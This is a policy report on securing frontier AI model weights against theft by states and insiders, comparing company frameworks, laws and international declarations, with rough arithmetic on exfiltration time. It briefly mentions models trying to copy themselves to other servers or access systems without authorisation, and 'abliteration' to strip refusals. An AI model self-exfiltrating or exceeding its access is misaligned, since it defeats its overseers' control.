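| SL5 | top states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | fully isolated networks, special hardware that runs the model but cannot release its weights |

The difference between SL3 and SL4 matters most for the four accused states. A company at SL3 should stop a criminal gang or an employee like Linwei Ding from taking its weights, but Russia's SVR or China's Ministry of State Security could probably still steal them without making the theft a national priority. At SL4, either agency would have to treat the theft as one of its most important operations.

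A company's security level depends on its weakest route to the model weights, so a list of its best defences is a poor guide to that level. If the company keeps the weights on an isolated network but lets a maintenance contractor connect a laptop to it, an attacker only has to compromise the laptop. Similarly, the SVR got into Microsoft's email through a forgotten test account.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Two years later, some of the necessary technology was still missing. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work for RAND, listed a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights among the ten most important things to develop. Bengio and colleagues expect that developers could make some improvements quickly, but that securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would probably take years.

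### What a limit on outgoing data buys

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, is a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, an intruder could copy it in about 2.2 hours, within a single evening after the security staff go home. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes a little over nine days.

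The limit on outgoing data gives defenders time to notice and interrupt a theft, but doesn't prevent one. Nine days would be plenty for a team that investigates every alert within a day, but not for Microsoft, which took about seven weeks to notice the SVR. To make the copying take seven weeks, the developer would have to keep outgoing data below 2 megabits per second.

Limits this strict conflict with the company's business because the machines that hold the weights must also send answers to customers. If a developer is answering 100,000 customers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and four bytes per token, the answers alone need 160 megabits per second, which is enough to copy out the weights in 14 hours. The developer could divide its machines into 100 groups, each limited to 1.6 megabits per second. An intruder in one group would then need 58 days, but one who controlled all 100 could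 copy a different part of the file from each and still finish in 14 hours.

A thief can also halve the copying time by storing each weight in half a byte instead of a full byte, usually with a small loss of model quality. An insider who can plug a one-terabyte drive into the right machine can copy the weights without using the network.

Limits on outbound bandwidth barely protect algorithmic secrets. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could send out 100 megabytes of design documents in 80 seconds. The limits also don't stop distillation, because the copier collects the model's answers through the same connection as every other customer.

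Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It didn't say what the limits are, so outsiders can't do this calculation for its models.

### What five developers promise

Developers set out their promises in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Most have an "if-then" structure. If tests show that a model could, for example, help a novice build a biological weapon, then the developer will protect the weights more strongly. The table compares what five developers promised in the versions in force in late 2025.

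| Developer and framework | Attackers covered | Attackers left out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | criminals, corporate spies, most staff, states' untargeted attacks | states that specifically target Anthropic, sophisticated insiders | staff, with a yearly outside review of procedures |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | not specified | not specified | an internal safety group and a board committee |
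| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | up to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities | top states' highest-priority operations | internal bodies |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | "hacking or exfiltration" in general | not specified | senior managers |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | "a motivated non-state actor" | states | staff responsible for each risk |

None of the five developers clearly promised to stop the strongest attacks by the most capable states. This is honest, given that RAND thought stopping them was impossible. But the attackers that Anthropic and xAI left out of their commitments include the intelligence services of the countries most often accused of wanting the technology.

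Google's stated promise goes furthest, but Google recommends SL4 only for models that could fully automate AI research. For models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends SL2, which a criminal syndicate could defeat. Google also treats the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because protecting one company's model does little good if a thief can steal an equally dangerous one from a competitor.

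OpenAI and Meta tied their promises to risk levels. At the "critical" level, OpenAI promised to halt development until its safeguards and security controls met a matching standard, and Meta promised to stop development. An outsider cannot tell from either promise which attacker the defences should withstand. Meta also qualified its promise at this level with the words "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which let it weigh security against cost.

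Anthropic has changed its security promise several times. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes an early version for ASL-3, the company's level for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Under that version, non-state attackers had to be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights", and theft had to be very expensive for states. In May 2025, shortly before first activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the promise so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights, the people who could steal them most easily.

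In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor. It could do so because the pledge was voluntary, but the change was public, so critics could object.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed independent assessment. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

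These figures measure risk management as a whole, not security alone. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. Their findings about wording and checks still apply directly to security promises. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, so an outsider couldn't tell whether they had kept their promises. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

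### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments don't set a minimum level of security or specify which attackers the safeguards should stop, so a company that invests a little and stays at SL1 could claim to have kept its promise.

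The clause repeats one that leading American developers had agreed with the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) assessed 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept those promises. Eleven of them scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average score was 17 per cent. A company with excellent but secret defences would also have scored zero, so the low scores show how little outsiders can verify and don't establish that the defences were weak.

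Two of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of large-scale distillation made the Seoul commitments. Z.AI signed at the summit, and MiniMax joined afterwards. Even if the allegations are true, the distillation did not break those commitments, because signatories promised to protect their own weights but did not promise to leave other companies' models alone. The commitments therefore do not protect American developers from Chinese signatories.

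Both companies do seem to have missed another part of the agreement, the promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Neither Z.AI nor MiniMax is among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues found. Mistral, IBM and Samsung are missing too. None of the missing companies faced a penalty.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the commitment's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement.

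The accord mainly concerns what the models might do. The companies commit to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of the four layers mentions an attacker who steals the weights. Some defences work against both dangers. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself to another server. But a company could satisfy its auditor about its models' behaviour and still leave the weights vulnerable to theft by a bribed employee.

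The outside auditor is the accord's main advance on most company frameworks, but its value will depend on what the auditor has to test. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, and the companies will meet to set the standards themselves. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had passed an audit after very different tests.

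The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them, which makes "binding" too strong a word.

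### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten AI principles, named after the Scottish house where the talks had begun in September. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon took part. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that facilitated the confidential drafting, does not intend the principles to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

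It is unclear how far the companies have committed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that they helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none has formally signed. It also notes that the principles contain no enforcement or reporting requirement, which matters more than whether the companies signed.

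Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists the headings of all ten principles. None mentions theft, and the closest to security is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a more relevant line, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Theft by a state is foreseeable, so a developer that left its weights poorly defended would find it hard to deny any responsibility for the resulting harm, though nobody could take it to court under the principles.

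One passage calls for red lines on biological weapons, AI that replicates itself, and attacks on critical systems, and acknowledges that these require international agreement. A red line against attacks is a promise not to carry them out, which six companies can't make on behalf of Russia or Iran.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025 to any company, including Chinese and American ones, that offers such a model in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

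"Adequate" is vague, so the EU has also published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". A regulator could reasonably count Chinese or Russian intelligence among the expected attackers, but the code doesn't expressly require defences against states. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.

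Companies can choose not to sign the code, but they are still bound by the duty. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. By contrast, a company that did nothing about its Seoul commitments risked only its reputation.

EU rules may also help governments learn of thefts. Under the code, signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days of learning of it. The AI Office doesn't have to publish the report, so the authorities could know about a theft without there being any public record of it.

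California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. Because companies write these frameworks themselves, the fines give them a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to make them vague. A company that says it "may consider" an audit can hardly violate its framework by not doing one.

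California's law does less to expose thefts. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency secretly copied a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report it.

### Whether voluntary standards are enough

Speed is the most obvious argument for leaving security to voluntary standards. The signatories of the White House accord had their first deadlines within about three months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine a developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years later. A company can also change a defence within days when a new kind of attack appears, as OpenAI tried to do after the axios incident. But signing quickly does little for security if the work that follows is slow, and the work needed to stop a state takes years under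 any system.

A second argument is that security depends partly on secrecy. A law that prescribed every control would give attackers a list of what to defeat. If a company chooses its own controls and keeps them private, an intruder has to discover them and risks being detected while doing so.

Secrecy hides bad security as well as good. The US government finalised a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models in August 2026. In September, for example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the scheme's standards were confidential and that companies didn't have to publish the results or even say whether they had taken part. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell a company that had passed from one that had never applied. An auditor with confidential access could solve most of this problem by publishing the level a company had reached and keeping the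 details private.

Voluntary standards also allow time to learn which measures work. Nobody has yet built a system that meets SL5, so a detailed law written today could require measures that turn out to be useless. The median score is 18 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues consider 54 per cent achievable. This gap suggests that companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, but that they don't do so on their own, even when a competitor has shown that a measure is practical.

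One likely reason is cost. Suppose that better defences cost a developer $1 billion a year and reduce the yearly chance that a state steals its best model from 15 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $4 billion in lost business, the defences save it an average of $400 million a year, which is less than it spends on them. If the thief would also do $20 billion of damage to other people, for instance by using the model for cyberattacks, the average saving to everyone, including the developer, is $2.4 billion a year, which is well above the cost. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a large part of the harm falls on people outside the company.

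Competition makes the problem worse because a developer that slows its researchers with strict access rules may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's new policy on pausing shows how much weight even a relatively cautious company gives to its rivals. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, which could let the whole industry lower its standards step by step. A legal minimum reduces this pressure because it applies to everyone in the market, but a developer that sells nothing in the EU can ignore the EU's minimum.

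Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on deciding alone what happens, according to Infobae. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much stricter approach, requiring developers to get government approval before training a powerful model. Regulators could withhold approval until the developer had shown that it could protect the weights, so a model that nobody could defend would not be trained and could not be stolen.

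The regulator would still have to decide which attackers a developer must be able to stop. Requiring SL5 would currently prevent every company under the rule from training a frontier model, while developers in countries without such a rule carried on. A requirement of only SL2 would leave approved companies exposed to every capable intelligence service. SL3 is a defensible legal minimum for now, because the measures exist and an auditor can test many of them. Moving to SL4 is harder for a company alone, because governments hold the classified intelligence about who is attacking and how. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share that intelligence with developers and help pay for defences that no single company can justify commercially.

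## Declarations signed without the four states

Since November 2023, governments or agencies of at least 35 countries have signed one or more of four international texts on AI safety and security. China, Russia, North Korea and Iran have signed none of them. All four texts are voluntary, and only two deal with theft.

The oldest, the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, is technical advice that Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart CISA published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. Six days later, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. They belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on supplies of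 chips, minerals and energy for AI.

### Who signed

Reports differ on who signed the Paris declaration. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and BetaKit counted six governments and ten companies, matching the first-day list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list published a day later in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose leaders had taken part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), and omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company on the Canadian list. Neither government explains the change.

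The wording also differs slightly. In Canada's version, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", though neither version includes a procedure for it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, are not on the list of signatories.

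The Call's 22 original signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

The ten signatories in San Francisco were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the meeting, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had already joined Pax Silica in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), but joining the group is not the same as signing the declaration.

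No country appears on all four lists. Only Britain and Japan signed both of the November declarations.

| | Guidelines (2023) | Call for Control (September 2026) | Paris Declaration (9 November 2026) | San Francisco Declaration (15 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | agencies of 18 countries, including the US | leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | 9 governments and 9 companies | 10 governments, including the US |
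| Whose conduct it covers | organisations that build or run AI systems | companies, governments and UN members | governments, researchers and developers | the signatory governments |
| Theft | advice on protecting weights and other assets | – | – | technologies whose theft by "hostile actors" would give them an advantage |
| Misuse | advice on testing models and limiting harmful use | testing before release | common tests, with a focus on cyberattacks and weapons | misuse of sensitive technologies |
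| Infrastructure | advice on securing computers and suppliers | – | alerts about serious cyber incidents | ports, transport, energy, communications, digital platforms |
| Checks | none | asks for independent testing | published test results; outside evaluation "where appropriate" | none |
| Penalties | none | none | none | none |

### Theft and "hostile actors"

The Guidelines contain the most practical advice on theft. The agencies warn about stolen weights and distillation. They advise developers to keep track of their models, data and code, restrict access to them, and monitor the customer interface for attempts to extract confidential information.

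They also recommend sharing a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If a customer repeats the calculation and gets a different code, someone has altered the file. A hash can reveal sabotage but not theft, because copying a file doesn't change it.

The San Francisco Declaration, which appears in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out the "sensitive technologies" its signatories agree they want to protect, but gives no technical advice. These technologies include software, materials, knowledge and components for AI supply chains whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The text doesn't mention model weights, but they would presumably count as software, and algorithmic secrets as knowledge.

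The signatories don't name China or define "hostile actors". The phrase could cover a spy agency, a criminal gang or a company, and "acquisition" needn't involve breaking any law. If a Chinese company wanted to buy cooling equipment for AI data centres from an Indian manufacturer, the US might regard the buyer as hostile while India saw it as an ordinary customer. The declaration contains no procedure for settling the disagreement, so India would apply its own law.

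News reports can make the declaration sound firmer than it is. VOA (2026) writes that the signatories will work together to stop theft and smuggling. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes joint working groups tasked with protecting critical technologies. In the declaration, the governments only call protecting these technologies "a shared endeavor" and decide to set up working groups. Of the five groups the State Department has proposed, one is for AI security and resilience and another includes supply chain security hubs. The other three are about innovation policy, the use of AI in industry and supply chain cooperation.

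The Paris Declaration has no clause on stealing weights. Its signatories refer approvingly to the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to protect unreleased weights, but they don't repeat that promise. Two other clauses are relevant to what might happen after a theft. Developers commit to having a way to shut down their models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes a stolen copy. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", editing a model's weights so it stops refusing requests. This clause seems to be aimed at open-weight models, but it would also apply to a stolen one.

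The text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) doesn't mention theft either. Its signatories were worried about AI systems that had accessed real computer systems without authorisation, which is a different problem from states breaking into AI companies.

### Misuse, testing and incident reports

The Paris signatories went further on misuse, committing to a common framework for testing frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository.

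Such tests could help defenders even if no attacker takes part. If they show that a new model finds software flaws that older ones miss, a power company learns that it has perhaps a few months to repair its systems before hackers can download a similar model.

The Paris text is weaker in its details. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. Governments and companies "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

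CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. A shared limit might be a test score above which no signatory would release a model. Without one, two developers can publish comparable results and make opposite decisions about release.

The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before release, but it doesn't make testing a legal duty, which only a government can do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call doesn't set up a UN agency or define the capability thresholds at which governments should act. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could do such work. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland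 propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But that agency's inspectors can only work in countries that let them in, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and again in 2009.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. This is a good argument about companies, but such threats are much less useful against a foreign intelligence officer who never leaves their own country.

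### Ports, power and data centres

The San Francisco signatories also agreed to treat the infrastructure behind AI as something to protect together. They list ports, transport, logistics and communications networks, and the energy and computer systems these depend on. They don't name data centres, but these clearly belong to the "physical and digital systems" that support AI supply chains.

The definition covers damage such as disruption or hostile control, however the attacker causes it. It would include a drone strike on a data centre as well as a hack, which makes it broader than RAND's security levels. The Emirates signed eight months after Iranian drones damaged two data centres there. However, the signatories don't promise each other air defences, repairs or spare computing power, so signing gave the Emirates no new claim to help after another strike. Bahrain, where drones damaged a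 third data centre, signed the Call and the Paris Declaration but not the San Francisco text.

### A warning from a supplier

Suppose a company in Osaka makes software that controls the cooling in AI data centres. Its customers include an American AI developer that signed the Paris Declaration, a British cloud company and a data centre in Abu Dhabi. An engineer discovers an intruder in the system that sends out software updates. The intruder could use the next update to get into all three customers' networks.

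The Guidelines advise organisations to have a plan for such incidents and to share what they learn, but the company has no duty to follow it. It hasn't signed the Paris Declaration, and only governments have signed the San Francisco one. So none of the four texts requires the company to tell anyone, though Japanese law or its contracts might. If neither does, it may prefer to fix the problem quietly and keep its customers.

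If the managers order the engineer to say nothing, the Paris Declaration becomes useful. The governments that signed it committed to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is the firmest promise that applies to the case, but it helps only if Japan has opened such a channel and an official accepts that an intruder at a cooling-software company is a systemic risk.

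By Wednesday, the engineer has told the Japanese government. In the Paris Declaration, Japan recognised the value of sharing timely information with other governments and with companies. That declaration's partners include Britain and the American developer, but not the US government. In the San Francisco Declaration, Japan affirmed with the United States, Britain and the United Arab Emirates that each one's security is "strengthened by the vigilance of all".

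Japan would probably warn everyone, because these are friendly countries and a warning has little downside. But it could wait a month without clearly breaking either declaration, because neither contains a deadline. The EU's code of practice, by comparison, normally sets a five-day deadline.

The American developer then has to act on the warning. The Guidelines advise organisations to be ready to switch to another product if a supplier's security isn't good enough. A developer with a replacement ready can disconnect the software the same day, but without one it has to either leave a possible intruder in its systems or let its chips overheat.

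The San Francisco signatories reaffirmed the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own policy. If investigators traced an intrusion to a Russian intelligence agency months later, Britain and Japan could impose sanctions and India could decline to, all without breaking the declaration. Russia would not have broken it either, because it did not sign.

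The proposed working group on security and resilience could close many of these gaps by agreeing on who calls whom, how quickly, and what a warning must contain. VOA's *미한 등 10개국, ‘AI 공급망 보호’ 선언…5개 분야 실무그룹 추진* notes that the announcement gave neither the groups' members nor the dates of their first meetings.

### What the signatories can achieve by themselves

Warnings work without the attackers' consent because attackers reuse their servers and code. If a group attacks 40 suppliers from the same server, one a day, and the tenth victim notices at once, an immediate warning lets the other 30 block the server. A warning that takes a week reaches only 23 of them in time. The attackers can switch to a new server, but they have to pay for it and risk making a mistake.

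Common standards help suppliers that sell in many countries, because a company that faces ten sets of security rules may spend more on paperwork than on defences. Customers can also compare suppliers more easily under one set of rules. The Guidelines are specific enough for a customer to copy parts of them into a contract, which makes those parts legally binding on that supplier.

A developer also benefits if fewer of its suppliers are weak. Suppose it depends on ten suppliers, each with a 5 per cent chance per year of letting an intruder through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40 per cent. If all ten reduce their risk to 2 per cent, it falls to about 18 per cent. But attackers adapt, and if they concentrate on one supplier in a country outside the agreement and raise its risk to 20 per cent, the total rises to about 33 per cent,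 even though the other nine remain at 2 per cent.

Governments can also enforce their rules better when they cooperate. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that, on the day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. American officials can't simply inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Singapore to check who its customers are, so they need the local authorities to agree to help.

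### What they cannot achieve

Better defences may make theft slower and more expensive, but they don't reduce a state's reasons to attempt it. None of the four texts commits its signatories to punishing an attacker. A state that expects no punishment can keep trying until it finds a supplier that ignored the warnings.

Because there are no penalties, a government could also sign the San Francisco Declaration and receive its partners' warnings without improving security at its own ports and suppliers. The other signatories could stop sharing information with it, but then they would lose its warnings.

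Governments also have to protect their sources, and a warning is more likely to leak when more countries receive it. They therefore tend to share their best intelligence in smaller groups, so more signatories don't necessarily bring better warnings.

The Paris Declaration's membership is a particular problem because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither government signed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it themselves, but Google and the six Chinese companies accused of distillation did not. A common testing framework that leaves out so many leading models would give defenders an incomplete picture of what hackers can use.

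The San Francisco signatories also do not promise to refrain from attacks themselves. The declaration does not forbid them from spying on one another's AI companies, and allies have spied on each other before.

### China's objection to exclusive groupings

On 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity". She objected to "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", in the translation that Tseng quotes, and said all parties should develop and govern AI together.

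The counterargument is that Pax Silica isn't directed against anyone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* quotes a source familiar with the matter, who said the declaration has "no language singling out China" and is about trusted countries building supply chains together. When the group began in December 2025, the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" (reliance on suppliers that could use it to exert pressure), not to isolate any one country.

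The claim about the wording is true, but the declaration still appears to be aimed at China. Jiji Press reports that the governments drew it up with China in mind. The governments also stress coordinated action against "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that Western governments commonly use about China. They describe themselves as "aligned partners", without saying how a country that isn't aligned with them could join.

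Mao's complaint about ideology is less convincing. The ten signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, as well as India and Japan. The signatories share a willingness to work with Washington on supply chains, not a political system.

There is also a practical reason to keep some cooperation exclusive. If Japan shared its warning about the Osaka intruder with a country whose spies might be responsible, they could learn that they had been found and hide the evidence. A group that shares such warnings has to leave out the states it suspects. This reasoning doesn't apply to published safety tests or accident reports, which would be more useful if Chinese developers took part.

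Britain may offer China and Russia a place in that wider discussion. Both are members of the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, and Libnanews reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI high on the agenda. China's objection also applies only weakly to the Call and the Paris Declaration, since the organisers of both invited further signatures. China could sign either without joining an American-led group, because the United States has signed neither.

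## Commitments that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea did accept

The four accused states have not joined the allies' AI declarations, but all of them have made other international commitments on hacking. In 2015 China promised the United States not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. All four accepted the UN's norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and signed its convention on cybercrime. None of these commitments would stop a spy agency from stealing a frontier model's weights for its own government's use.

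| Text | Which of the four accepted it | What a government promises not to do |
|---|---|---|
| US-China understanding (2015) | China | steal trade secrets by computer to give companies an advantage |
| G20 leaders' statement (2015) | China, Russia | the same |
| UN norms (2015 and 2021) | all four | damage critical infrastructure; harm emergency response teams' systems |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | China | – |
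| UN cybercrime convention (2025) | all four signed | – |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | China, Russia, Iran | – |
| US-China AI incident channel (2026) | China | – |

### The understanding of September 2015

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding in Washington on 25 September 2015. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

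The condition about intent excludes most espionage from the promise. This suited the United States, whose agencies also spy on foreign companies but, according to American officials, don't pass what they find to American businesses. If China's Ministry of State Security copied the weights of an American model, it would keep the promise by using them to sort intercepted messages but break it by giving them to a Chinese developer to build a competing product. The intrusion would look the same to the victim in both cases, and intent is hard to prove. Prosecutors failed to show, for example, that Linwei Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government.

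The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity coming from their territory. Ministers would review the answers twice a year, and the governments would use a hotline to deal with disputes. This part of the deal could have been more useful than the ban, because a government's response to a request for help is some of the best evidence of its role in an attack. But it depended on continued talks, which lapsed after three rounds by the end of 2016 and one more, under a new name, in October 2017.

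Obama could threaten sanctions because in April 2015 he had signed an order that let the US Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from their thefts. Nine days before he announced the deal with Xi on cyber theft, he called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that he threatened sanctions again as he announced the deal.

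China denied that it was behind the hacking (Los Angeles Times, 2015), so Xi was able to promise to refrain from it without admitting anything. But the two governments had no agreed baseline for measuring improvement.

G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, adopted almost the same sentence at their November 2015 summit in Turkey. Iran and North Korea are not members.

### Whether the hacking fell, and why

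The best-known count comes from the US security company FireEye. According to SecurityWeek, it identified 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups linked to China since early 2013, 182 of which affected American organisations. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) describes the 182 as attacks on US "critical information infrastructure". This is probably a mistake, because the other 80 intrusions were all abroad, which would mean FireEye found none at American companies outside critical infrastructure.

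FireEye reported that intrusions by these groups had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the deal, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. Thirteen groups were still active between the announcement and June 2016. The Diplomat describes the deal's effect as small.

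FireEye's own report, *Redline Drawn* (2016), offers other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, which would also have stopped officers from stealing secrets on the side. In 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly traced a large campaign to a Chinese army unit. The following year US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, thought the embarrassment from both had contributed.

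The count may also exaggerate the fall. The blog emptywheel (2016) complained that FireEye didn't show where the decline had occurred, and pointed out that companies often discover break-ins months or years later. Suppose hackers break into 20 networks every month, and investigators discover a quarter of the break-ins within three months and the rest within a year. A graph drawn today would show 20 break-ins a month until a year ago and only about five a month recently, a fall of 75 per cent, even though the actual number hadn't changed. Late discovery can't easily explain a decline that began two years before the report, though it may explain part of the low figures at the end. If hackers had become more careful, their break-ins would also have been harder to count.

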